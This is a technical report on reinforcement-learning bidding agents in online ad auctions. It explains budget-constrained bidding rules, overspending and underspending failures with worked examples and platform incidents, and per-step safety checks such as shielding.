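# Safety constraints for reinforcement-learning agents that spend a budget, with automated bidding as the main case

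## How an automated bidding agent spends a budget

In automated bidding, software sets an advertiser's bids in online advertising auctions. The advertiser chooses a goal, such as making as many sales as possible, and a budget, usually for one day. The software, called a bidding agent, decides how much to offer for each chance to show the ad. Many bidding agents are now trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Such an agent spends the advertiser's money in thousands of small purchases that no person reviews. Engineers therefore want to give it safety constraints, which are requirements it must meet even if breaking them would earn more reward. Which constraints are useful depends on how the agent spends the budget.

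### The auction

Advertisers bid on impressions, and an impression is one display of one ad to one user. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sale runs. When someone opens a video app, an ad slot becomes available. The app's sales system sends a request for bids through an exchange to all competing advertisers, bidding software answers for each of them, and the exchange shows the highest bidder's ad. Companies such as Meta, TikTok and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou now each run the whole chain themselves.

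The winner typically pays the second-highest bid instead of its own. If the two highest bids are €3.00 and €2.20, the highest bidder gets the impression for €2.20. A bid therefore determines whether the advertiser wins, but not how much it pays. If an impression is worth €3 to the advertiser, raising the bid from €3 to €4 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between €3 and €4, and then the advertiser pays more than the impression is worth. Lowering the bid to €2 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between €2 and €3, and then the advertiser loses an impression it could have bought for less than its worth. Bidding the impression's true worth is therefore best in a single auction if the advertiser has plenty of money. An advertiser on a budget doesn't meet that last condition, because a euro spent now can't be spent on later impressions.

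The "worth" is an estimate, because nobody knows at the time of the auction whether the user will click or buy. A separate prediction model gives the agent a probability to use instead.

Advertisers hand the job to software mainly because of scale. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (Mou, Huo and colleagues, 2022) reports that on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, between a hundred and ten thousand impressions come up at every moment, about a million advertisers compete for them, and the system has a few milliseconds for each decision. Software is also more convenient. Advertisers using older interfaces had to type in a bid for each group of keywords, while automated ones need only a goal and some limits, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Google, which sells such tools. The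 oldest product of this kind tries to get as many clicks as possible from a daily budget.

### The best bid under a budget

Number the impressions on offer in one day from 1 to N. Let vᵢ be the value of impression i to the advertiser and pᵢ its price, which is the highest bid anyone else makes. Let xᵢ equal 1 if the agent wins the impression and 0 if it does not. With a budget B, the problem is:

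maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ B

If the agent could see every price beforehand, it would buy the impressions with the most value per euro until the money was gone. A Lagrange multiplier turns this shopping list into a bidding rule, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Recommender*, go through the steps. Drop the limit, and instead charge the agent λ points of value for every euro it spends, with λ ≥ 0. The quantity to maximise is then:

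L = Σ vᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ pᵢxᵢ − B) = λB + Σ (vᵢ − λpᵢ)xᵢ

The term λB is a constant, and the sum falls apart into one separate term per impression. Winning impression i helps when vᵢ − λpᵢ ≥ 0, in other words when pᵢ ≤ vᵢ/λ. The agent does not know pᵢ when it bids, but under the second-price rule it has no need to. A bid of b wins whenever the price is below b, and leaves the price as it was. So the agent can simply bid the threshold:

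bᵢ = vᵢ/λ

This buys everything worth buying at the charge λ and nothing else. The right λ makes total spending exactly B, and no other selection within the budget can then have a higher value. For any selection that costs B or less, L is at least as large as the value won, because the bracket is zero or negative. The bidding rule maximizes L, and at the right λ this maximum equals the value the rule wins. If the budget would buy everything on offer, λ is zero and the limit does not matter. Economists call λ the shadow price of the budget, which is roughly the extra value that one more euro would bring.

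Four impressions and a budget of €10 are enough to see the rule at work.

| Impression | Value | Price | Value per euro | Bid at λ = 1.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | €4 | 2.0 | €6.67 | won |
| B | 9 | €6 | 1.5 | €7.50 | won |
| C | 5 | €5 | 1.0 | €4.17 | lost |
| D | 2 | €4 | 0.5 | €1.67 | lost |

The agent spends €10 and wins a value of 17. Any λ between 1 and 1.5 gives the same result. At λ = 0.9, the agent bids €5.56 for C and wins it too. If C arrives first and A second, only €1 is left when B comes, and the agent ends the day with a value of 13. At λ = 1.6, the agent bids only €5.63 for B, loses it, and leaves €6 unspent.

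Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, write the rule as b = λv, so their λ is the reciprocal of the λ used here. In this report's notation, an advertiser who maximises profit (value minus payments, both in money) should bid v/(1 + λ).

The auction format matters more, because in a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. The agent therefore has to bid somewhat below v/λ, by an amount that depends on its estimated chance of winning at each possible bid. It still applies the charge λ to spending, but its bid is no longer simply proportional to v. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google's ad exchange moved to the first-price format in 2019. Research on learned bidding agents mostly still uses the second-price rule.

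### Why λ has to move during the day

*Bidding Machine* (2018) computes λ in advance for a profit-maximising advertiser by setting the expected spending over all auctions equal to B and solving for λ. The equation is easy to solve because expected spending falls steadily as λ rises, but it requires the distributions of prices and predicted click rates for the whole period, and retraining the click model is enough to change the answer. Li, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024) that the best λ on an actual day depends on the values and costs of all the impressions in the stream, including those that have not arrived yet.

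An agent therefore starts from an estimate and corrects it. A simple correction, which Balseiro and Gur analysed in 2019 for the profit-maximising bidder and which Aggarwal and colleagues summarise, works after every auction:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − B/m))

Here p is the payment just made (zero after a loss), m is the number of auctions in the day, and η is a small step size, of the order of 1/√m. A payment above the average share B/m raises λ and lowers the next bid, while a run of losses does the reverse. If values and prices are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the shortfall against the best plan in hindsight grows in proportion to √m, so the shortfall per auction shrinks as the number of auctions rises. But if an adversary picks the values and prices, no bidding rule can in general guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum.

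In real markets, evening traffic differs from early-morning traffic, and the differences partly repeat from day to day. Methods that learn from many past days could use these patterns, which a rule that aims to spend the same amount in every auction cannot do.

### A day of bidding as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning treats the day as a chain of decisions in which each one changes the starting point of the next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. In bidding, one episode is normally one day, divided into T steps. Mou and colleagues fill in the parts as follows:

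- The state sₜ consists of the budget left, the time left and the budget already spent.
- The action aₜ is a bid level that the agent holds for the whole step. The agent wins impression j when aₜvⱼ reaches the price, so aₜ plays the part of 1/λ.
- The reward rₜ is the total value of the impressions won during the step, and the cost cₜ is the total paid for them. The remaining budget falls by cₜ.

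Other designs give the agent more inputs. The agent in *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Safin, Khirianova and colleagues, 2026) receives eight numbers, including the predicted click rate and the share of the day's expected traffic that has already passed.

A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. Running it for a day produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, whose return is the discounted sum of the rewards, Σ γᵗrₜ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return. The discount matters more here than in many other tasks because it gives the agent a mild incentive to spend early. Mou and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their simulated training, so over 96 steps a purchase in the last step counts for about 38% as much as the same purchase in the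 first.

Most of the methods rely on the Q function, Q(s, a): the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It satisfies a recursion:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γ · E[Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))]

A higher bid level raises the first term, because the agent wins more impressions now, but lowers the second, because less money is left in the next state. The Q function adds the two terms, and the best bid level is the one with the highest total.

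Mou and colleagues built a simulated advertising system in which a day has 96 steps of 15 minutes. Each step brings 100 to 500 impressions, or 9,600 to 48,000 a day. A hundred advertisers compete, with budgets of 31,000 to 36,000 yuan, and the bid level can range from 0 to 1,000 yuan. Spread evenly, such a budget allows about 320 to 375 yuan per step. The agent makes only 96 choices a day, and each one applies to hundreds of auctions before the agent can revise it.

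Step lengths differ in practice. Yang and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval, and Safin and colleagues use an hour. *OneBid* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's system changes its multiplier about every 10 minutes, although each response must still arrive within tens of milliseconds because so many campaigns send requests at once.

Training usually handles the budget crudely. Mou and colleagues end the training episode when the money runs out, and Li and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, set all later rewards to zero. The only penalty for running out of money is therefore the reward the agent fails to collect. The same is true of money left over at midnight, so the agent can lose reward by spending too quickly or too slowly.

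### A second limit: the price of a result

Many advertisers care about what each customer costs them as well as about the total. They set a limit C on the cost per acquisition (CPA), which is money spent divided by the number of purchases or other conversions obtained. If vᵢ is the expected number of conversions from impression i, the limit reads:

Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ C · Σ vᵢxᵢ

A limit on return on spend sets a minimum value for every euro spent, which is the same inequality as a CPA limit with the ratio inverted. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) calls bidding with only a budget Max Return, and bidding with a CPA limit as well Target-CPA. *TUGB* (2026), another bidding framework, starts from both the budget and the CPA limit.

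Each limit gets its own multiplier: λ_B for the budget, λ_C for the CPA. The same argument as before gives the bid:

bᵢ = vᵢ · (1 + C·λ_C) / (λ_B + λ_C)

With λ_C = 0, this is the old rule. With the CPA limit alone, it becomes bᵢ = (C + 1/λ_C)·vᵢ, so the agent bids more than C per expected conversion. It can still meet the limit because it pays less than it bids under the second-price rule, and because the limit applies to the average cost, so cheap conversions can offset some that cost more than C.

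A high CPA at noon can recover by evening if the afternoon's conversions cost less, but money spent in the morning can't be recovered. A campaign may also have only one limit that matters, either the CPA target or the budget. Li and colleagues report in *OneBid* that advertisers using Kuaishou's main conversion-based product typically set no budget or a very loose one, because the platform compensates them for any overspending. Results from such campaigns are good evidence about keeping a cost ratio on target, but much weaker evidence about making a fixed budget last all day.

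### Training on records and training in the market

An agent can learn from a platform's logs of past campaigns, without bidding in the live market or spending an advertiser's money. It can train directly on the recorded states, actions and rewards, which is called offline reinforcement learning, or it can practise in a simulator that replays old impressions at their recorded prices.

Simulator results can be misleading, though, as Mou and colleagues found when they tested ten bidding policies both in a simulator and on live traffic at Alibaba. The real system uses a rough valuation to cut about a million candidates to about a hundred, then holds an auction among those. The simulator covered only the auction, because data from the first stage are too bulky to store and replay. It also kept prices constant, while real rivals change their bids. Each policy's simulator score was the value it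 won as a fraction of the best achievable with all prices known. The policy with the highest score, 0.91, did 2.5% worse than the comparison policy in the live test. The policy ranked seventh in the simulator had the best live result, a gain of 4.4%. Across all ten, the rank correlation between simulator and live results works out at about −0.5. Ten policies are too few to conclude that simulator rankings tend to be the reverse of live ones, but they are enough to show that this simulator could not identify the best policy. Newer test systems are more realistic in some respects. Yang and colleagues let 48 simulated advertisers bid against each other at once, though the traffic is still replayed.

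Training logs contain only the bid levels that earlier policies chose, so the learned Q function's estimates for other bid levels are guesses, and some are too high. An algorithm that looks for the action with the highest estimated value will tend to choose bid levels whose values are overestimated.

Live training avoids both problems because the rewards and prices are real. But to learn whether a higher bid level gives better results, the agent must bid higher with an advertiser's money. In *HOBA*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) assume that free exploration can use up a day's budget within minutes. Live training is also slow, because one episode lasts 24 hours. Li and colleagues (2024) describe the common compromise, which is to run many agents in parallel on live campaigns for a while, train a new policy offline on the data they collected, deploy it, and repeat. Mou and colleagues use this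 approach and keep the live experiments close to a policy already in use.

### How bidding agents are built in 2026

The oldest kind of agent is a feedback controller, which lowers bids when spending or CPA runs above its target and raises them when it runs below. Controllers are still used, often alongside learned policies and sometimes as a layer beneath them.

Offline reinforcement learning is the standard way to learn a policy from logs. Its main algorithms differ in how they handle actions that the logs do not contain, whose value the learner would have to guess. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of these actions, while implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating them during training.

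Generative agents use methods from language models. A Decision Transformer is trained on logged days, each represented as a sequence of states, bid levels and "returns-to-go", the reward still to come at each point, and learns to predict the next bid level. In use, the operator enters a high return-to-go, and the model produces the bid levels that went with such returns in the past. Cui and colleagues point out that if the logs hold both high and low bids that worked well in similar situations, a model trained to predict the average will choose a middling bid that worked in neither case. Their system keeps several distinct candidates and uses a learned value estimate to choose among them. *OneBid*, another generative agent, has been fully deployed at Kuaishou since May 2026. Its training is entirely offline. After initial training on logs, it samples several candidate bids for a situation,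 ranks them with a learned critic (an estimate of the Q function), and shifts the policy towards the better ones, with a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. In live comparisons, the system raised Kuaishou's advertising revenue, net of compensation to advertisers, by 2.2%.

Some designs add a language model as a planner. In *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads the campaign's limits and past results and writes a short strategy before the bidding period starts. A Decision Transformer then sets the bid levels, with that strategy as part of its input. The language model does not make the individual bidding decisions because it is too slow and too imprecise with numbers.

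On-policy agents learn from the results of their own current behaviour, so they constantly need new interactions. Safin and colleagues use simulated auctions for this. They run the same campaign 16 times, score each run by its clicks, and make the actions from above-average runs more likely. The learned part only adjusts, within fixed bounds, how strongly an existing controller reacts. Wu and colleagues train their agent on live traffic but limit what it may try. Every two minutes it picks one of five ready-made bidding policies, and once an hour a language model resets the permitted range of bids. A bad choice therefore means two minutes of bidding with a policy that already works tolerably well.

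## Overspending and underspending

Mou and colleagues describe two extremes of spending that they consider dangerous. A bidding agent may spend its budget extremely quickly at a high CPA, probably because it keeps bidding very high, or extremely slowly, probably because it keeps bidding very low. In the bidding rule b = v/λ, λ is far too low for the budget in the first case and far too high in the second.

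An advertiser can also end up paying more than the budget, because on real platforms some charges arrive after the agent has stopped bidding. That makes three failures:

- **Early exhaustion:** the budget is gone long before the episode ends, though total spending never exceeds it.
- **Overdelivery:** the total spent or charged is more than the budget allows.
- **Underdelivery:** a large part of the budget remains at the end of the episode, although the agent could have won worthwhile auctions with it.

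Advertisers tend to use "overspending" for both early exhaustion and overdelivery, but the two need different remedies. A cap on total spend prevents overdelivery but not early exhaustion.

### One campaign, three days

In this example, an advertiser has a budget of 960 yuan for a day of 96 steps, each 15 minutes long. It wants as many conversions as possible and has set no CPA limit. The table shows three ways the day might go. The figures are invented, but the steady day's CPA is close to the 20 to 24 yuan per purchase that Mou and colleagues measured in live tests on Taobao.

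| Day | Spending per step | Steps with money | Total spent | CPA | Conversions | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 yuan | 96 | 960 yuan | 20 yuan | 48 | 0 |
| Fast | 40 yuan | 24 | 960 yuan | 40 yuan | 24 | 0 |
| Slow | 2 yuan | 96 | 192 yuan | 12 yuan | 16 | 768 yuan |

The agent stays within the budget on all three days, so a monitor that only compares spending with the limit would accept them all, including the day that brings in only a third of the sales the advertiser could have had. The share of the budget spent is 100% on both the steady and the fast day, so it doesn't distinguish them, and CPA makes the slow day look best. The number of conversions correctly ranks the steady day first, but it isn't known until the day is over, and on a real day nobody knows that 48 conversions were possible.

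The CPAs differ because an agent that bids higher wins extra impressions that cost more per conversion. In an average step, the fast agent gets one conversion for 40 yuan and the steady agent gets half a conversion for 10. The extra half costs 30 yuan, or 60 yuan per conversion. The fast agent keeps paying that rate for six hours. If the day starts at midnight, it runs out of money at 6 a.m., before most customers have started shopping.

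### Bids that are too high

A learned agent may bid too high because its Q function overestimates bid levels that are missing from the logs, or because it trained against prices that no longer hold. An inflated value estimate v can also cause overbidding. The bid is proportional to v, so a prediction model that outputs twice the true conversion probability doubles every bid. Navah Hopkins, product liaison at Microsoft Advertising, writes in Search Engine Journal's *Why Do Budgets Overspend Even With A Target ROAS or CPA?* that some advertisers count the same sale under several headings or report inflated sale values. The bidding software then records strong returns that don't exist and spends more.

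Advertisers on Meta's platforms have complained for years that their budgets run out too early. According to The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024), Meta's automated shopping campaigns spent about 75% of the daily budgets of two clients of a Philadelphia marketing agency within a couple of hours on 14 February 2024. The price of a thousand impressions had risen from under $28 to roughly $250, and sales were close to zero. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the case.

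Advertisers made similar complaints during the 2025 holiday season, but the price pattern was different. In AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), advertisers report that the system spent whole daily budgets, and sometimes 150% of them, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. Few of the people who saw the ads bought anything. Three advertisers also said that campaigns that normally paid $30 to $60 per thousand impressions were now getting traffic at around $10, of a kind they had not asked for. CPA is the price of an impression divided by the chance that it leads to a conversion, so it can rise because impressions become more expensive or because they become less likely to convert. An upper limit on bids helps limit the price of impressions, but it doesn't stop the system from buying cheap ones that are unlikely to convert.

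Meta told AdExchanger that it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further worrying trends. In September 2026, AdExchanger's *Feeding On Vertical Video; Trying To Make Muse Happen* still described pacing problems on the platform as routine, though only in passing. These articles are good evidence that budgets sometimes run out early and that this hurts people. None of them establishes what went wrong inside the system, so they are poor evidence about whether a learned policy caused it.

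A daily budget limit gives an advertiser little protection when it is set far above expected spending, as an earlier failure at Meta showed. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, many advertisers on Meta set the limit at 10 to 20 times what they expect to spend, in case a product suddenly becomes popular. They rely on a separate cap on the cost per conversion to hold spending down on ordinary days. One Sunday in April 2023, those cost caps stopped working. An advertiser who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, under a daily limit of $50,000, found at 9 a.m. that Meta had spent $60,000 and brought hardly any visitors to the site. This was within the permitted maximum of $62,500, because Meta's rules at the time let it spend up to 125% of a daily budget.

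### Late charges and the last hours of the day

Overdelivery can happen even if the agent stops bidding when the money is gone. *Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains how it happens at DoorDash, an American delivery company that sells ads on its platform. DoorDash charges the advertiser when a customer who clicked on an ad places an order. The system sets a daily spending goal and stops showing the ads once the charges reach it. Customers who clicked earlier may still order afterwards, and the advertiser pays for those orders too, up to a billing cap.

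Suppose the worked campaign paid 20 yuan per order instead of paying for impressions. The 48th order brings the charges to the full budget of 960 yuan, and the ads stop. If 40 people have clicked but not yet decided, and one in ten of them orders, four more charges bring the bill to 1,040 yuan, about 8% over budget. To finish on budget, the system would have had to allow for those likely charges and stop the ads at 880 yuan.

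A common safeguard against underdelivery makes the overrun larger. LinkedIn engineers described it in 2014 as Fast Finish. Their system spread the budget over the first 22 hours of the day and, if money remained, stopped limiting the rate of spending for the last two. At DoorDash, removing the limit produced a burst of clicks just before the campaign reached its goal, so many customers were still undecided when the ads stopped. Large corporate campaigns ran about 11.5% over their goals in the last week of May 2024 and nearly 25% over in the first week of June. The May figure may understate the problem, because some campaigns had used up their budgets earlier in the month.

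DoorDash deducts daily overspending from the advertiser's monthly budget. A campaign that overspends by 25% every day uses up a 30-day budget in 24 days and then shows no ads, which the company calls a blackout.

Garg and colleagues changed both the timing of the release and its suddenness. The original Fast Finish started at the same time for every campaign. The new version starts later for campaigns with a record of overspending, which gives the normal pacing system more time to reach the goal without any release. If r is a campaign's actual spending divided by its goal, averaged over a period such as the past six months, the start time t, as a fraction of the day, is:

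t = t_min + (t_max − t_min) · √((r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min))

Garg and colleagues illustrate the settings with t_min = 0.85, t_max = 0.95, r_min = 1.03 and r_max = 1.50. With these values, on a 24-hour day, the release starts at 20:24 for a campaign that has overspent by 3%, at about 22:02 for one that has overspent by 25%, and at 22:48 for one that has overspent by 50%. The campaign at 25% gets about two-thirds of the possible delay, although its overspending is less than halfway from r_min to r_max, because the square root rises steeply at first.

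The pacing system keeps a campaign out of a share of auctions, picked at random. This share is called the throttle rate. The new version also makes the release gradual by lowering the rate minute by minute over about an hour instead of dropping it to zero at once.

Under the formula, a later start reduces overspending, but the improved spending record then moves the start earlier, and the overspending returns. The engineers therefore let updates move the start time only later, and recalculate it from scratch at fixed intervals. They list finding a better solution as an open problem.

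In a one-week live test, DoorDash split the budget of every paced campaign between the old and new versions. Average overdelivery fell from 7.0% to 4.7% overall and from 7.7% to 4.1% for the 28 largest campaigns, and ads stayed live 45 minutes longer per day. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that statistical significance is hard to reach when testing on advertisers, who are far fewer than users, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also don't report how much money was left unspent, which matters because Fast Finish exists to prevent underdelivery and a later start could bring some of it back.

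### Rival agents that move the prices

Rivals' bids set the price that an agent pays. If an agent bids €3.00 and its strongest rival raises its bid from €2.20 to €2.80, the agent still wins the impression but pays 27% more, so its budget runs out sooner. If the rival bids €3.10 instead, the agent loses the impression and spends nothing. The same bid can therefore lead to early exhaustion or underdelivery, depending on how much rivals change their bids.

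Many of the rivals are also bidding agents that adjust to what they observe, and these adjustments may never settle. Leme and colleagues found in 2024 that even simple agents can keep cycling in almost regular patterns. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the movement can be chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range prediction becomes practically impossible. Each agent in the paper's model multiplies all its values by a single number, like the bid level used here, and adjusts that number to meet a target for return on spend.

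They prove that a market of such agents can be designed to imitate any of a broad class of systems as closely as one likes, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. That construction is elaborate, but when agents adjust in separate steps, as real ones do, two agents and two items are enough for chaos if the steps are large. An agent that overcorrects its bids after an unexpected result can help cause the next one.

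These results come from models that leave out budget limits. Instability also need not ruin the market as a whole. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and colleagues (2023) and Lucier and colleagues (2024) on closely related bidding rules, under which the agents together obtain at least half of the best possible total value whether or not their bids settle. This total counts each advertiser's gains only up to what it could pay. Because the guarantee covers all advertisers together, a single advertiser can still spend too fast on a given day. The practical consequence for someone building one agent is fairly modest. Yesterday's correct λ may be wrong today, and a simulator with fixed prices can't show by how much.

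### What a daily budget and a CPA target mean

Whether a day's spending counts as overdelivery depends on what the budget figure means, and on the large platforms it usually means an average. Google's *About spending limits* describes one maximum for the day and another for the month, and its *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says that advertisers cannot opt out or use the budget setting as a fixed daily cap. Amazon adopted a similar policy in *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023), and Hopkins describes Microsoft's version. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing* (2025) and OpenAI's *Daily budgets*, which covers ads in ChatGPT, apply the longer limit to a week instead of a month.

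| Platform | Most on one day | Limit or average over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google (most campaigns) | 2 × daily budget | 30.4 × daily budget per month |
| Microsoft | 2 × | average over about 30.4 days |
| Amazon | 2 ×, or 1.25 × if the advertiser chooses | average over a month |
| Meta (without budget sharing) | 1.75 × | 7 × per week |
| OpenAI | 2 × | 7 × per week, Sunday to Saturday |

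With a daily budget of 960 yuan, Google's rule would permit 1,920 yuan on one day and 29,184 yuan in a month. Google calls any spending above the daily average "overdelivery". Here, the term means only spending above one of these limits, which Google covers. The limits would still allow the campaign to spend 1,920 yuan every day and run out of money on the 16th, so it needs good pacing to prevent that.

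Averaging can raise spending above what the advertiser intended without breaking any limit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026) reports that Google emailed advertisers in February 2026 to say its systems would start trying to spend the full monthly amount even for campaigns that run only at scheduled times. A campaign that runs only on weekdays would have to spend about 40% more than its daily budget on each active day to reach that amount. An advertiser who had turned off weekends to save money has to lower the budget as well.

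CPA targets are averages too, as Google's *About Target CPA bidding* confirms. Hopkins describes such a target as an instruction for optimisation that does not limit spending. A platform may spend more late in the month to make up for slow days earlier.

A change Google made on 17 August 2026 shows the difference between a target and a cap. Until then, campaigns short of budget often paid less per conversion than their CPA target, because the system lowered their bids to make the money last. The system now steers them towards the target itself. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target that has been paying $5 per conversion. Its cost per conversion will move closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. Google says in its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that the old behaviour confused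 advertisers and made results unpredictable when they changed their budgets. It also says that the change to bidding does not directly increase spending.

If spending stays the same and the cost of a conversion doubles, the advertiser gets half as many conversions. Suppose the worked campaign, which gets 48 conversions for 960 yuan on a steady day, had a target CPA of 40 yuan. If its cost per conversion rose to that target, the same spending would buy 24 conversions, the same number as on the fast day, without exceeding the budget or the target. Early data suggest a similar pattern. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign managed by Smarter Ecommerce went from beating its return target by about 20% to roughly matching it within three weeks. The figures are the company's own and cover only campaigns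 it can access.

### Why agents leave money unspent

One cause of underspending is conservative training. If the logs come mostly from campaigns that spent 2 to 5 yuan per step, conservative Q-learning will undervalue the bid levels that would have spent 10, and the new policy will also spend too slowly. More training on the same data doesn't fix this. Mou and colleagues point out that a fixed data set isn't guaranteed to contain enough examples from the most rewarding region. If the logs contained mostly high bids, the same training would push the policy towards overspending.

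Tight return targets have a more direct effect, which *HALO* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) works out for the shopping platform Shopee. As the bidding rule implies, an advertiser whose only constraint is a budget does best with the constant bid level that spends it all. *HALO* shows that this level falls short of a plan made with perfect foresight by less than the value of one impression. The expected return never rises as the bid level goes up, so if the advertiser also requires a minimum return and the budget-spending level misses it, the agent has to multiply that level by some factor below 1. It then wins fewer impressions and leaves part of the budget unspent.

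If the advertiser in the worked example insisted on a CPA of at most 12 yuan, the slow day might be the best possible result, even with 768 yuan unspent. That would not be underdelivery as defined above, since the remaining auctions were not worthwhile at the advertiser's own price. Google warns advertisers that a target that is too low leads the software to pass up clicks that could have become conversions. Before blaming an agent for unspent money, one has to check whether the advertiser's limits allowed it to buy more.

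An agent that wins few auctions has little data to learn from. On the slow day the campaign gets one conversion every 90 minutes on average. If conversions arrive independently, about 85% of the steps contain none, and the agent can hardly tell a good bid level from a bad one. A count that averages 16 typically varies by about 25% in either direction by chance alone. Google recommends judging a CPA target over at least 30 conversions, where the typical variation is 18%, and its tool suggests no new target for campaigns with fewer than 7. An agent that bids too low can therefore keep doing so, because it gets too little evidence to justify a higher bid level.

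The shortage of evidence gets worse when a campaign's limits change. Dong and colleagues report that about a third of campaigns change their budget or return target within a day. They argue that, under the usual training methods, attempts that failed under the old limits help very little in finding a bid level for the new ones.

They relabel each failure, treating the amount actually spent as the budget. If the agent held one bid level throughout the slow day and spent 192 yuan of its 960, that day becomes a training example of the best constant bid level for a budget of 192. With many such examples, the system can build a curve from budgets to bid levels and use it to choose a level for a new budget. However, the method needs runs across a wide range of bid levels, and the high ones cost money unless they are simulated.

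### Whether unspent money is a harm

One could reasonably object that the slow day's disappointing sales are poor performance, not a safety failure. The advertiser still has 768 yuan and can spend it tomorrow.

The usual way of scoring bidding agents understates the objection. It counts the value won but gives no credit for unspent money, so the slow day, with 16 conversions, ranks below the fast day, with 24. The ranking changes if unspent money counts. The next table shows the value of the conversions minus the money spent, under different assumptions about what one conversion is worth to the advertiser.

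| Worth of one conversion | Steady day | Fast day | Slow day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 yuan | −96 | −528 | +96 |
| 24 yuan | +192 | −384 | +192 |
| 30 yuan | +480 | −240 | +288 |
| 50 yuan | +1,440 | +240 | +608 |

The steady day costs 768 yuan more than the slow day and brings 32 more conversions, or 24 yuan per extra conversion. If a conversion is worth less than 24 yuan, the advertiser is better off on the slow day. The fast day is better than the slow one only if a conversion is worth more than 96 yuan. For most plausible values, then, early exhaustion hurts this advertiser far more than underdelivery does.

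Overspending and underspending also cause different kinds of loss. An advertiser can't recover money its agent has spent on worthless impressions unless the platform refunds it. After the failure of April 2023, an agency executive told AdExchanger that thousands of small businesses were now choosing between rent and groceries. An advertiser that underspends misses sales but still has the money and can spend it later.

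The platform loses as well, since the unspent 768 yuan would have gone to it or to the sites showing the ads. Platforms therefore have their own reason to treat underspending as a fault, which is relevant to an advertiser when a platform's software spends aggressively to use up the budget. The platform's lost revenue is hardly a safety problem for the advertiser.

Still, safety requirements should sometimes limit underdelivery. The lost sales may be impossible to recover, as with fresh food that must sell today or seats for tonight's concert. An advertiser may also depend on the volume that an earlier policy delivered. With this kind of dependence in mind, Mou and colleagues count a day as unsafe if a new policy's total reward falls too far below that of the policy already in use, whatever the cause.

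Unspent money can also lead to overspending. Under a monthly average, the system may add the slow day's unspent 768 yuan to the next day's 960. The total of 1,728 yuan is still below the daily maximum of 1,920, and at the fast day's rate of 40 yuan per step, the system would spend it in under 11 hours. DoorDash's overruns began in much the same way, when a rule released leftover money late in the day.

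Even if an advertiser would not mind a day of low spending, at least one requirement has to set a minimum for what the agent achieves. This is also a matter of design, because if the requirements only set upper limits on spending, an agent trained to avoid violations can satisfy them all by bidding rarely or never.

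## Why checks on single actions fit poorly when harm accumulates

Several well-known safety methods in reinforcement learning check one action at a time. For example, software tests a robot's planned movement and blocks it if it would end in a crash. A similar test of single bids would easily miss the fast day and the slow day of the worked campaign, because each consists of steps that would do little harm alone.

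### Checks from robotics and formal verification

A per-step check accepts or rejects an action by looking only at the current state and that action. It needs a cost function c(s, a), which measures how dangerous an action is in a given state, and a limit w:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every step t

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives collision avoidance as an example. Whether a car is about to hit something depends on its present situation, regardless of the route it took to get there. Another of the paper's examples is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single wrong release breaks the glass, and the robot cannot repair it afterward.

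When a check rejects an agent's action, a shield supplies a replacement before the rejected action takes effect. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents. The designer writes the safety rule in a logical language and adds a rough model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the agent can avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that lead to such states. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or replace a forbidden choice before it takes effect.

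One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore refuses to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 could arrive before the valve can close. So a check on a single action can include a good deal of planning. In tests with simulated robots, a car, a submarine game and this tank, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones.

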